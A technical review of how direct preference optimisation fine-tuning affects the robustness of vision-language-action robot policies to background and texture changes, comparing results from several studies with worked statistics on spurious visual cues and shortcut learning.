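# Spurious visual cues in robot manipulation policies fine-tuned with direct preference optimisation

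## What does direct preference optimisation change in a robot policy?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a model on pairs of examples, one better and one worse. It was developed for language models, where each pair is two answers to the same question. Since 2024 roboticists have applied it to robot manipulation policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. For these policies, each pair is two movements or two whole attempts at a task. The aim is usually to raise the success rate, and in some experiments DPO does so. In others, the fine-tuned policy succeeds less often than the original when the background colour or an object's texture changes. One suspected reason is that the training made the policy rely more on parts of the image that are irrelevant to the task.

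Most of these policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs). Developers build a VLA by further training a large image-and-text model to output robot actions.

### One control step

*OpenVLA* (2024) introduced a 7-billion-parameter model of the same name. Its weights are public, and every preference-training experiment below used it. Suppose its instruction is to stack the red block on the green one. A camera beside the robot takes one picture, which the software scales to 224 by 224 pixels. Two networks called vision encoders convert patches of the picture into lists of numbers. Each encoder produces 256 lists, according to *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). The model joins the two sets, projects them into the space it uses for words, and feeds them to a language model, Llama 2, along with the instruction.

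The language model then outputs seven tokens. A token normally represents a fragment of a word, but OpenVLA's developers reassigned the 256 least-used tokens in the vocabulary to robot actions. Three of the seven tokens give the change in the hand's position, three the change in its orientation, and one the state of the gripper. For each dimension, the developers divided the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data into 256 equal bins, one per token. If that range ran from 2 cm left to 2 cm right for sideways steps, each bin would cover about 0.16 mm. The arm makes the movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats about six times a second on a single high-end consumer graphics card.

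OpenVLA's only visual input is the current image. The model processes the pixels of the table in the same way as those of the blocks, and nothing in the architecture marks either as relevant, so the policy must learn any distinction between them during training.

Because the output is a string of tokens, the model assigns every possible action a probability equal to the product of the seven token probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. DPO needs the logarithm of this probability, which is a sum. A second family of VLAs produces continuous movements by flow matching, which refines random noise step by step. These models have no formula that computes the probability of an action quickly. *CrossVLA* (Liu, 2026) uses the negative of the model's prediction error, averaged over four points of the refinement, as a stand-in, which allows the same loss to be applied to both families.

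### Behaviour cloning and what it leaves out

A VLA first learns its actions by behaviour cloning, supervised training that makes a policy reproduce demonstrated actions. Write $\pi_\theta$ for the policy with weights $\theta$, $q$ for the instruction, $o_t$ for the picture at step $t$ and $a_t$ for the action that the demonstrator took. The loss is

$$L_{\text{BC}} = -\sum_{\text{demonstrations}} \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, q),$$

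so it falls as the demonstrated actions become more probable. OpenVLA's developers ran this over 970,000 demonstrations and went through the data 27 times. Experimenters then usually clone some further demonstrations of their own task. The result is the base policy, the policy as it stands before any preference training.

A well-known weakness of cloning is that errors compound. A small error takes the arm to a position that no demonstrator visited, which makes the next prediction worse. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) cites theoretical work in which the accumulated shortfall grows with the square of the task's length.

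Cloning's other limitation, which matters more here, is that its loss has no term for what the robot should avoid. Robots often fail as they work, for example by dropping a block or knocking over a half-built tower. Cloning can leave out recordings of these failures, give them less weight or imitate them, but none of these options teaches the policy that the action was a mistake. *GRAPE* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) and *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) both use preference training so that the policy can learn from failures as well.

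### The loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, devised the method to simplify the usual two-stage procedure. Developers had first trained a reward model to score answers the way people would, then used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high scores, with a penalty for drifting far from its starting point. The second stage has a known solution, in which the policy's probability for an answer is the starting policy's probability multiplied by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$ and normalised. Solving this formula for the reward gives $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the new probability to the old, plus a term that depends only on the question. That term cancels when one compares two answers to the same question, so comparisons can train the policy directly, without a separate reward model.

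For a robot, the picture and the instruction take the place of the question, and an action takes the place of the answer. The loss on one preference pair is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta m), \qquad m = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_w \mid o,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_w \mid o,q)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_l \mid o,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_l \mid o,q)}.$$

Here $a_w$ is the preferred action and $a_l$ the rejected one. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the base policy. The preference margin $m$ measures how much more the trained policy favours the preferred action than the reference policy does, in log-probability. The logistic function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ controls how close the trained policy stays to the reference policy, and a smaller $\beta$ lets it move further away. Liu set $\beta$ to 0.1.

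In an invented example, the gripper holds the red block a little short of the green one. The preferred action carries the block further across, and the rejected action opens the gripper too early. The reference policy gives the preferred action a probability of 0.10 and the rejected action 0.20. When training starts, the trained policy is identical to the reference policy, so the margin $m$ is 0 and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$. After some updates, the trained policy gives the two actions probabilities of 0.15 and 0.10. The log-probability of the preferred action has risen by $\log 1.5 = 0.405$ and that of the rejected action has fallen by $\log 2 = 0.693$, so $m = 1.099$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is now 0.640.

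The DPO loss depends only on the margin. A policy that gave the two actions probabilities of 0.05 and 0.033 would have the same margin and the same loss, although the preferred action would be half as likely as before. DPO therefore changes how likely one action is relative to another, compared with the base policy. Each update pushes the preferred action's probability up and the rejected one's down, with more force on pairs whose margin is still low or negative. The loss contains no term for which part of the image produces the change.

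Zhang and colleagues applied the same loss to whole attempts, a variant known as trajectory-wise preference optimisation (TPO). They treated each action as depending only on the current picture and the instruction, so that the probability of a trajectory $\zeta$ is a product over its $T$ steps and its log-ratio is a sum:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\zeta \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\zeta \mid q)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid o_t,q)}.$$

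The margin is the preferred trajectory's log-ratio, summed over its actions, minus the same sum for the rejected trajectory. Small changes add up. If each of 100 actions in a successful attempt becomes 2 per cent more likely, the attempt's log-ratio rises by about 2. The two attempts start from the same state but soon diverge, and from then on their actions are paired with different camera images. A single preference label also covers every step, including the good actions the robot took before it dropped the block.

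### Where the pairs come from

Unlike a language model, which can answer the same question twice, a robot that has dropped a block cannot go back to the identical scene and try another action. Xia and colleagues note that this makes true action pairs hard to collect, so experimenters tend to manufacture the rejected action. Liu ran the base policy, added random noise to its actions, and made about 200 pairs for each group of tasks. Chen, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Conditioning via Track-Following Preference Optimization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, drew the desired motion onto the image and took the rejected action from a different recorded moment. Both methods make pairs easy to produce, but neither guarantees that the rejected action is a mistake the robot would make on its own.

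*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) replaces preference pairs with single examples, each labelled desirable or undesirable. Training raises the probability of desirable examples relative to the reference policy and lowers that of undesirable ones. A set of $n$ preference pairs becomes $2n$ separate examples.

Whole attempts are easier to compare than single actions. Zhang and colleagues scored each attempt by whether it succeeded, how well it met spatial constraints at each stage, and the probability the policy assigned to it. They then paired the best attempts on each task with the worst. Pairing each of the top five with each of the bottom five, for instance, yields 25 pairs.

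Liu tested OpenVLA on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, without changing the surroundings. Average success rose from 62.75 to 73.2 per cent after DPO. This gain needs some caution because the base policy scored well below the 76.5 per cent average that OpenVLA's developers had published for the same four groups of tasks. Liu attributes the gap to decoding settings. The comparison before and after DPO is still fair, but it starts from a weakened baseline.

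### Offline training

Standard DPO is offline because the preference pairs are fixed before training begins. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with online reinforcement learning, where the model keeps generating new behaviour during training and receives a score for it.

The robot does not move during offline training. Suppose the updates happen to shift the policy towards letting go of the block a centimetre too high. No new picture shows the block bouncing off the tower, so nothing corrects the error unless a recorded pair already covers it, and the error appears only when somebody runs the finished policy. An online algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) would let the robot, real or simulated, drop the block and would then make that action less likely.

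Liu and colleagues compared PPO with direct preference optimisation on OpenVLA in a simulated pick-and-place task, and PPO performed better. They suspect that the sparse reward made good and bad attempts hard to tell apart, and that the robot met situations that differed from those in the recordings. The comparison does not distinguish between these explanations. Zhang and colleagues kept the data fixed only within each round of training. They trained the policy on one batch of preference pairs, had it make new attempts, ranked those, and trained it again.

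### Spurious cues, causal features and visual shifts

Xia and colleagues found that DPO left a policy less successful than its base policy on a changed background. In their block-stacking task, a simulated robot stacks blocks against a white background in the original version and a grey one in the altered version. The blocks can stand in the same places in both versions, and the same movements stack them.

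A causal feature is one that determines which action is right, here the position and orientation of the blocks. A spurious visual cue is an image feature that goes with the right action in the training data but does not determine it, here the colour of the table. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, put the distinction in a formula. With $u$ for the causal feature, $v$ for the incidental one and $a$ for the action, an ideal policy satisfies

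$$P(a \mid u, v) = P(a \mid u).$$

Once the positions of the blocks are given, the colour of the table should make no difference to the action.

Training data can make table colour a spurious cue in a weak or a strong way. In the weak case, every demonstration took place on a white table, so white accompanies every correct action and no example shows that it is irrelevant. The policy may come to depend on the white table without anyone noticing. In the strong case, the colour varies with the behaviour. If most of the good recordings came from the white table and most of the bad ones from a grey table, colour alone would separate most of the good recordings from the bad.

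Researchers call the resulting fault shortcut learning. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) defines it as using a predictive correlation that is easier to learn than the intended rule but fails when conditions change. Tong and colleagues also include ease in their definition, in which a network learns the shortcut when it can extract $v$ more easily than $u$, even if $u$ predicts the right action better. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists viewpoint, background and lighting among the usual incidental factors in robot data.

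A visual shift is a change of background, texture, lighting or camera that leaves the correct behaviour the same, such as moving the blocks from the white table to the grey one. Moving the blocks to other positions on the white table changes where the arm has to go, so it is not a visual shift.

Background and texture need separate treatment. Liu and colleagues separate them in their benchmark, using unseen tables to change the background and new surface patterns on the objects to change the foreground. Xia and colleagues also separate them, testing texture in a different task, the assembly of three pieces, where they replaced red blocks with wood-grained ones. A new table leaves the blocks' pixels unchanged apart from reflections and edge contrast, whereas a new texture changes the pixels the policy must use to locate the target object. A policy that ignored the table completely could still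 fail on wood-grained blocks if it had learned to find blocks by their red colour. If the instruction names a block by its colour, repainting the block also changes the task.

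## Do policies become worse under new backgrounds and textures after DPO?

Two simulation studies suggest that policies become worse under new backgrounds after DPO. In both, a policy fine-tuned with DPO stacked blocks slightly more often than its base policy on a white background but less often on a grey one. The evidence on textures is much weaker. On real robots, preference-trained policies did better than their base policies under visual shifts, but the trials were small and only one included ordinary DPO.

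Xia and colleagues report the most detailed numbers. In *WMPO*, Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025) ran nearly the same tests on a different base policy. Both groups used DPO as a baseline for a method of their own. Researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than the baselines, so a low DPO score may partly reflect a poor DPO setup.

### Training from human corrections

Xia and colleagues used four simulated tasks: operating a coffee machine, stacking three blocks, assembling three pieces and fitting a square part onto a peg. They trained OpenVLA by behaviour cloning on 300 demonstrations of each task to produce the base policy. A person then watched this policy attempt the tasks and, when the robot got into difficulty, took over with a 3D mouse to correct the movement. The researchers labelled the last ten actions before each takeover as undesirable and the rest as desirable.

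They then compared several ways of training on these recordings. For DPO, they created the rejected action by adding Gaussian noise (random errors drawn from a bell curve) to the base policy's predicted action. For TPO and KTO, they used the timing of the takeovers to label recorded behaviour as good or bad. Two further baselines, DAgger and Sirius, used no preferences. Both clone the original demonstrations and the new recordings together, but Sirius gives the human corrections more weight.

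Their own method is action preference optimisation (APO). They presented it at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 under a new title, *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization*. APO builds on KTO and tries to fix a mismatch between tokens and movements. Two neighbouring action tokens may stand for movements a fraction of a millimetre apart, but an ordinary token loss treats them as no more alike than any other two tokens. APO converts the predicted tokens back into a movement and measures its distance $l_i$ from the recorded movement in example $i$. It then sets the weight of each example from that distance:

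$$w_i = \frac{l_i}{\sum_j l_j}, \qquad \lambda_D = 1 - e^{-\beta_D w_i}, \qquad \lambda_U = e^{-\beta_U w_i}.$$

The sum runs over the examples in a training batch, and $\beta_D$ and $\beta_U$ are constants. The weight $\lambda_D$ applies to desirable actions and grows as the policy's prediction gets further from the recorded action. The weight $\lambda_U$ applies to undesirable actions and is largest when the policy is about to repeat an undesirable action.

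For the first comparison, the researchers collected 50 recordings per task and tested the fine-tuned policies in unchanged scenes. DPO raised success on the coffee task from 44 to 52 per cent and left stacking at 46 per cent, but it lowered success on assembly from 44 to 28 per cent and on the peg task from 28 to 22 per cent. TPO also lowered success on the peg task, to 18 per cent. In one check on a different model, π0-FAST, TPO reduced success from 68 to 48 per cent on the coffee task and from 64 to 52 per cent on stacking.

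Preference training can therefore make a policy worse even when the background and textures stay the same. A low score on a grey background could result from this general damage, so the comparison has to include the score on the original background.

### Measuring the visual part of the loss

The excess drop does this. It is the fine-tuned policy's fall in success under a visual shift minus the base policy's fall under the same shift. With $S$ for the success rate in per cent,

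$$\text{excess drop} = \left(S_{\text{tuned}}^{\text{original}} - S_{\text{tuned}}^{\text{shifted}}\right) - \left(S_{\text{base}}^{\text{original}} - S_{\text{base}}^{\text{shifted}}\right).$$

The excess drop is positive when the visual shift reduces the fine-tuned policy's performance more than the base policy's. It is zero if fine-tuning lowers performance by ten percentage points both with and without the shift.

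Xia and colleagues did not calculate this quantity, but they published all four success rates for both the grey-background stacking test and the wood-grained assembly test. For each fine-tuning run, they combined 20 interaction trajectories from the changed scene with 20 demonstrations from the original one. They tested the resulting policies in both scenes.

The fine-tuning data therefore included the grey background and the wood-grained blocks. A low score in these tests means the policy failed to adapt to a scene it had just trained on. The base policy had not trained on these scenes, so it is more surprising when a fine-tuned policy scores lower than the base policy.

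The table gives their success rates in per cent, with the excess drop in percentage points.

| Training | White background | Grey background | Excess drop | Red blocks | Wood-grained blocks | Excess drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 46 | 42 | – | 44 | 10 | – |
| DPO | 50 | 26 | 20 | 30 | 2 | −6 |
| TPO | 36 | 32 | 0 | 40 | 8 | −2 |
| KTO | 46 | 46 | −4 | 42 | 6 | 2 |
| APO | 62 | 46 | 12 | 40 | 12 | −6 |
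| DAgger | 46 | 46 | −4 | 30 | 4 | −8 |
| Sirius | 48 | 42 | 2 | 18 | 2 | −18 |

DPO and TPO, each tested on background and on texture, make four comparisons. Only DPO on the grey background shows a specifically visual loss.

### The grey background

On the white background, the DPO policy stacked the blocks in 50 per cent of its attempts, compared with 46 per cent for the base policy. On the grey background, the DPO policy fell to 26 per cent and the base policy to 42 per cent. The DPO policy therefore dropped 20 points more than the base policy, (50 − 26) − (46 − 42). General damage to the policy cannot explain this, because it could still stack blocks in the original scene.

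The TPO policy scored ten points below the base policy on both backgrounds, so its excess drop is zero. Its training seems to have harmed stacking in general. In the first comparison, which used 50 recordings from the white background, TPO raised stacking success to 54 per cent. The smaller set used here, with some recordings from the grey background, may have caused the harm.

The excess drop can be misleading. APO had an excess drop of 12 points only because it improved on the base policy by more on the white background (16 points) than on the grey one (4 points). An excess drop indicates harm from the visual shift only when the fine-tuned policy also performs worse than the base policy in the changed scene, as the DPO policy did.

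Taken alone, this experiment is weak evidence that DPO made the policy less robust to visual changes, because the result could be due to chance. The published success rates are all whole multiples of 2 per cent, which suggests that each is based on 50 attempts. On that assumption, the base policy stacked the blocks 21 times on the grey background and the DPO policy 13 times. The 95 per cent confidence interval for this 16-point difference runs from about −2 to 34 points. The excess drop combines four such success rates, so its interval is wider, from about −7 to 47 points. It is also the largest of the four comparisons, and the largest of several noisy results tends to exaggerate the true effect.

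Zhu and colleagues found a loss of about the same size in the same test, which strengthens the case. Their paper is mainly about training a policy inside a video model, which predicts what the camera would see after each movement. For their base policy, they trained OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA, to imitate 300 demonstrations per task, and set it to output eight movements at a time. The base policy then attempted each task 128 times in one condition and 1,280 times in another, and they built DPO pairs from its successful and failed attempts. Because each pair consists of whole attempts, this version of DPO is closer to what Xia and colleagues call TPO.

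They tested every policy from 128 starting states. On the white background, the base policy stacked the blocks in 46.9 per cent of attempts. DPO raised this to 53.9 per cent with the smaller set of attempts and to 57.0 per cent with the larger one. On the grey background, the base policy scored 46.1 per cent and the DPO policy 34.4 per cent. The DPO policy's success rate therefore fell about 19 points more than the base policy's if the grey result is for the policy trained on the smaller set, or about 22 points more if it is for the one trained on the larger set.

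The uncertainty shrinks with more attempts. The interval for the 11.7-point difference on the grey background runs from about 0 to 24 points. The interval for the excess drop runs from 2 to 36 points with the smaller training set and from 5 to 39 with the larger. These intervals cover only chance in the test attempts. They don't measure how much better or worse the result might be after fine-tuning the same policy again with another random seed.

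Both studies found a similar loss in the same comparison, which there would be no reason to expect if the first study's 20-point loss were a chance result among four comparisons. However, the studies are not fully independent, because Xiao Ma of ByteDance is an author of both, and both used the same stacking task with the same change from white to grey. Neither result shows how a DPO policy would handle a patterned tablecloth or a cluttered kitchen counter.

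The differences between the studies also narrow down the possible causes. Xia and colleagues suspect that DPO did poorly in their first comparison because it learned only from artificial mistakes. Zhu and colleagues used real failures and still saw a loss on the grey background, so artificial mistakes cannot be the whole explanation. Zhu and colleagues also describe the changed scenes as unseen, whereas the policy in the earlier study had trained on grey recordings. The loss can therefore occur without a failed attempt to learn the new background.

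Further training on the robot's own attempts does not seem to cause the loss by itself either. Zhu and colleagues used the same number of attempts to train a policy with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an online reinforcement learning method that compares the scores of several attempts. The GRPO policy scored 47.7 per cent on the grey background, slightly above the base policy. Their own method reached 50.0 per cent.

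Both studies also tested a non-visual change by moving the peg to random positions. The DPO policies succeeded slightly more often than the base policies, at 14 versus 12 per cent in the earlier study and 16.4 versus 14.1 per cent in the later one. These results do not suggest that DPO made the policies more fragile under every kind of change. However, they are only loosely comparable with the results for visual shifts, because the peg belongs to a different, harder task on which the base policies already failed most of the time.

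Zhu and colleagues write that the DPO results suggest "reliance on spurious visual cues", which they infer from the success rates. Xia and colleagues did not test which cues their policies used and do not offer this explanation for the loss on grey.

At least two explanations fit the success rates. After DPO, a policy might treat the white background as a sign that a certain movement is right, which would be a spurious cue in the strict sense. Or it might look at the blocks as it should but locate them less accurately against grey, because fine-tuning disturbed how it processes edges or contrast. Either problem would make it drop more blocks on the grey background. The success rates show that the background affected the DPO policy more than the base policy, but they don't establish that the policy had learned a spurious cue.

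### Wood-grained blocks

The texture tests are harder to interpret because the base policies had already lost most of their success on the new textures. In the study by Xia and colleagues, the base policy assembled the red pieces in 44 per cent of attempts and the wood-grained ones in 10 per cent, so a fine-tuned policy could score at most ten points lower on the wood-grained pieces. The DPO policy scored 2 per cent on them, probably one success in 50 attempts compared with the base policy's five.

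The excess drop here is −6 points, meaning that the DPO policy lost fewer points than the base policy under the new texture. This is because the DPO policy started from a lower success rate, assembling even the red pieces in only 30 per cent of attempts. Proportionally, it lost more, keeping 7 per cent of its original success while the base policy kept 23 per cent. There were too few successes for either calculation to show whether DPO made the policy more sensitive to the new texture.

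The cloning baselines suggest that the low score had little to do with preferences. DAgger and Sirius trained on recordings from the same changed scene without a DPO loss, and reached 4 and 2 per cent. Their success rates on the red pieces also dropped sharply, to 30 and 18 per cent. On this task, any fine-tuning on the small mixed set of recordings seems to have risked damaging the policy. On the grey background, however, both cloning methods matched or slightly exceeded the base policy, while the DPO policy fell well below it.

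Zhu and colleagues replaced the red base of the assembly with a dark wooden one. The success rate of their base policy fell from 19.5 to 10.9 per cent. The DPO policy's rate fell to 7.8 per cent, from 23.4 or 26.7 per cent depending on the amount of training data. The DPO policy therefore lost between 7 and 10 points more than the base policy, but the 95 per cent interval for this difference includes zero in both cases. With the wooden part, the DPO policy succeeded in 10 of 128 attempts and the base policy in 14.

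The researchers' own method had a larger excess drop than DPO in this test, between 12 and 21 points, although it scored highest on the wooden part, at 16.4 per cent. Its drop was larger because it had improved so much on the red part. As with APO on the grey background, judging by the excess drop alone would make a better policy look more fragile.

Both studies found lower success on wood after DPO, by eight points in one and three in the other. These drops are consistent with either a small real loss or no loss. A useful test would need a milder texture change, so that the base policy still succeeds often enough for a further drop to be detectable.

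### Results on real robots

Xia and colleagues also taught a real arm to fit a square part onto a stick, using 100 demonstrations and 20 recordings with human corrections. They tested TPO on this arm, but not DPO. TPO raised success from 65 to 75 per cent in the unchanged scene. When they replaced the white tablecloth with a brown one, the base policy succeeded in 10 per cent of attempts and the TPO policy in 20 per cent. When they replaced the black stick with a green one, the figures were 25 and 45 per cent.

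The excess drop for TPO is 0 points on the brown tablecloth and −10 points on the green stick, so there is no sign of a loss of visual robustness. But each figure is based on 20 attempts, and on the brown tablecloth TPO succeeded four times and the base policy twice. The base policy had already lost nearly all its success there, which again left little room for a further drop. The researchers do not specify whether the 20 recordings included the changed scenes. If they did, the gains show that the policy adapted to those scenes and are weaker evidence of how it would perform in unseen ones.

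APO did better than TPO in all the real-robot tests, with a success rate of 30 per cent on the brown tablecloth and 55 per cent with the green stick. Zhu and colleagues tried DPO on a real arm with a similar task and saw success rise from 53 to 60 per cent, measured over 30 attempts, but they tested it only in the unchanged scene.

Zhang and colleagues ran more visual tests on a real robot than either of these groups. They trained a base policy by cloning 320 demonstrations of picking up objects, pressing buttons and knocking things over. The policy then attempted each of 15 tasks five times, and the researchers selected 30 of the 75 trajectories for preference training. They collected all the data in one environment, so the altered backgrounds in their tests were new to the policy.

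In the ICLR version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues report relative gains of 51.79 per cent on familiar tasks and 58.20 per cent on unseen ones. On familiar tasks with the real robot, success rose from 45 to 67.5 per cent, which is a gain of 22.5 percentage points, or 50 per cent in relative terms. The unseen tasks also include new objects, new actions and reworded instructions, so the 58.20 per cent figure does not measure visual robustness.

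In real-robot tests with visual changes alone, success with a noisy background rose from 38 per cent before preference training to 56 per cent after it, over 50 attempts for each policy. When extra objects were also on the table, it rose from 30 to 53.3 per cent, over 30 attempts each. The 95 per cent interval for the 18-point gain with the noisy background alone runs from about −1 to 37 points. This gain is about as large and as uncertain as the loss that Xia and colleagues found for DPO on the grey background.

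The excess drop is a fair comparison only when both scenes use the same tasks, which is true of four of the pick-up tasks. Each policy attempted each of these tasks ten times per scene. The base policy succeeded in 18 of 40 attempts with the usual background and 14 of 40 with the noisy one. Preference training raised these counts to 27 and 22. The excess drop was 2.5 points, or one attempt in 40, so training did not make the policy noticeably more sensitive to the background.

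Such small counts are unstable, as the individual tasks show. With the noisy background, the preference-trained policy's successes out of ten attempts fell from seven to one with a banana but rose from four to eight with a salt bottle. Testing only one of these objects could therefore have led to a wrong conclusion about the effect of backgrounds.

In a February 2025 version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues added a baseline that applies DPO to single steps. This is the only one of these real-robot experiments that tests ordinary DPO under a visual shift. Success rose from 45 per cent with the base policy to 50 per cent with DPO on familiar tasks, from 38 to 44 per cent with a noisy background, and from 30 to 40 per cent with a noisy background and extra objects. These gains amount to two or three more successful attempts in each group. They are too small to show that DPO improves visual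 robustness, but they do not support the idea that DPO always reduces it.

The simulation and real-robot results may both be right, because the experiments differ. Zhang and colleagues trained one policy on many tasks and objects, while the policies that got worse in simulation were trained for stacking. Training on bananas, bottles and buttons may have made the policy less likely to tie its movements to one scene. The visual changes also differ. A uniform grey background alters the contrast around every block, while a noisy background may leave the target object's edges clear. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

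Liu and colleagues had a benchmark that could have helped, but their visual tests compared PPO with cloning and left out DPO.

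## How far do policies already rely on incidental visual features before DPO?

Before any preference training, the success rate of Xia and colleagues' base policy fell by more than half on wood-grained pieces, so behaviour cloning had already made the policy heavily dependent on how the pieces looked. If base policies often have such weaknesses, performance could decline after DPO because DPO strengthens a dependence that cloning created.

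### Causal confusion

Researchers described this problem in imitation learning before VLAs existed. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine give the example of a neural network that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. The images include a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the network doesn't brake. A second network, trained on the same images with the dashboard hidden, drives well. Causal confusion means mistaking something that accompanies the expert's action for its cause.

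To reproduce the effect, the researchers printed the player's previous action as a small number on the screen of Atari games. In Pong, the policy that could see the number predicted unseen demonstrations better than a policy without it, but scored lower when it played the game. Low error on demonstrations therefore does not rule out causal confusion, because the misleading cue is present in those demonstrations too. For the same reason, testing a robot only on the white table where it trained does not rule out causal confusion.

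Unlike a brake light, a background does not change with the robot's actions. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) still groups the driving cases with robot policies that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint. It describes these failures as a persistent hazard of imitation learning, with each case so far needing its own fix. Some researchers attribute the failures to a change in the situations the policy encounters and avoid the term "causal confusion".

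### Hiding the target object

Policy Contrastive Decoding (PCD) tries to correct a VLA's reliance on the background while the robot is running, without further training. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied it to OpenVLA, Octo and π0 in *Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models*, presented at ICLR 2026.

At each step, the software makes a second copy of the camera image without the target object. A person or an object detector marks the object in the first image, a tracking model follows it through later ones, and another program fills the gap with plausible background. The policy then computes action probabilities for both images. With $o$ for the original image, $\hat{o}$ for the one without the object and $q$ for the instruction, the corrected probability is

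$$\pi^*(a \mid o,q) = \frac{1}{C}\,\pi(a \mid o,q)\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid o,q)}{\pi(a \mid \hat{o},q)}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $C$ makes the probabilities add up to 1 and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a policy gives moving left a probability of 0.6 and moving right 0.4. With the object hidden, the figures are 0.8 and 0.2. Seeing the object made moving right more likely, so PCD favours it. With $\alpha = 1$, the corrected probabilities are 0.36 for left and 0.64 for right, and the robot changes direction.

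Octo and π0 do not output probabilities directly, so a smooth probability curve was estimated for each dimension of the movement from 24 sample actions per image.

The researchers made small edits to OpenVLA's camera image. Moving a patch of light reduced the policy's "action prediction performance" by 36 per cent, and moving a drawer handle reduced it by 32 per cent. They do not define this measure, so the figures should not be read as percentage-point losses in success. They treat both edits as background changes, but the handle's position would be a causal feature in any task that involved pulling it.

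Their tests of success rates are easier to interpret. A change in brightness cut success by 48 per cent for OpenVLA in simulation and by 75 per cent for π0 on a real robot. When OpenVLA had to pick up a drinks can, its success rate was 25 per cent in the original scene, 24 per cent with a few extra objects and 14 per cent with many. With PCD, the rates were 40, 39 and 36 per cent.

The policies in these experiments had no preference training, so their sensitivity to the scene did not come from DPO. But a darker image may lower success by making objects harder to find, even in a policy that had learned no spurious cue. The researchers also produced heat maps of the image regions that influenced OpenVLA's output. In one, the instruction was to move a blue bottle near a sponge, but the map was brightest on a drinks can that had appeared often in training. This is consistent with OpenVLA having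 learned to associate the can with certain movements. However, the researchers published maps only for failed attempts, so it is unclear how different the maps for successful attempts would look.

PCD's gains are another sign that the base policies gave the target object too little weight. Across nine simulated tasks with 300 attempts each, the best setting for each model raised average success by a relative 50.6 per cent for OpenVLA, 29.7 per cent for Octo and 8.9 per cent for π0. In the first version of the paper, OpenVLA's average rose from 17 to 24 per cent, a relative gain of 41 per cent, and π0's rose from 65 to 70 per cent. On six real-robot tasks, PCD raised π0's average success by a relative 108 per cent. Success on the hardest task, stacking a cube, rose from 5 to 10 per cent, which is one extra success in 20 attempts.

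The correction makes the policy process two images at every step, which raised OpenVLA's computing time per step from 0.86 to 1.77 seconds. The real robot took only 24 per cent longer to finish its tasks, because much of that time is spent moving the arm.

One check supports the explanation that PCD works by isolating the object's influence. When 60 per cent of the can's pixels were left visible in the masked image, OpenVLA's success fell from 40 to 27 per cent, close to the 25 per cent it achieved without PCD. But the masked image also contains the robot's arm, whose position should affect which movement the policy chooses. PCD therefore reduces the influence of everything except the target object, including some useful information, and its gains do not identify which background features had misled the policy.

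### Swapping the camera views

An experiment can distinguish reliance on a cue from general fragility if the cue points to a particular wrong action. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test, built from two LIBERO tasks in which a simulated robot puts a bowl on a red plate. The bowl starts in a different place in each task, and the instruction names that place. The researchers filmed demonstrations of each task from a separate range of camera angles, then swapped the ranges and tested the policy again.

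The original LIBERO scenes contain two bowls, but the researchers removed one. A policy could therefore succeed after the swap by either following the instruction or looking for the only bowl. A policy that relied on the camera view would reach for the now-empty spot where the bowl had stood in training.

Human reviewers watched every attempt and scored it 1 if the robot clearly performed the task associated with the camera view, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous, and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction, whether or not it succeeded. The average of these scores is the degree of shortcut learning.

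The experiment covered three models: Diffusion Policy, which takes no written instruction; MiniVLA, a smaller model that outputs action tokens as OpenVLA does; and π0. When each task's range of views was narrow or the two ranges were far apart, all three relied completely on the camera view and never succeeded after the swap. Widening the ranges or moving them closer together reduced the reliance. π0 had already been trained on large robot datasets, so broad pretraining did not prevent the problem.

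Extra camera viewpoints helped only if they did not identify the task. In another experiment, the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each of the ten tasks its own viewpoint, and MiniVLA's success after the swap fell to zero.

Xing and colleagues explain these results with a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Let $u$ stand for the causal features, such as the bowl's position, and $v$ for the camera view. The training data has two equally large parts that share no positions and no views, and within each part position and view are independent. Seeing the view then reveals which part the example came from, which is one bit of information about the position. Dividing this by the average entropy (a measure of variety, in bits) of $u$ and $v$ gives

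$$\bar{I}(u,v) = \frac{2I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)} = \frac{4}{D+4},$$

where $D$ is the sum of the entropies of position and view within the two parts. If each part has one position and one view, $D = 0$ and $\bar{I} = 1$, so the view reveals the position exactly. If each part has four equally common positions and four equally common views, $D = 8$ and $\bar{I} = 1/3$. The view still reveals which part the example belongs to, but no longer which of the four positions is right. The formula describes the correlation available in the data, and a particular network may use more or less of it.

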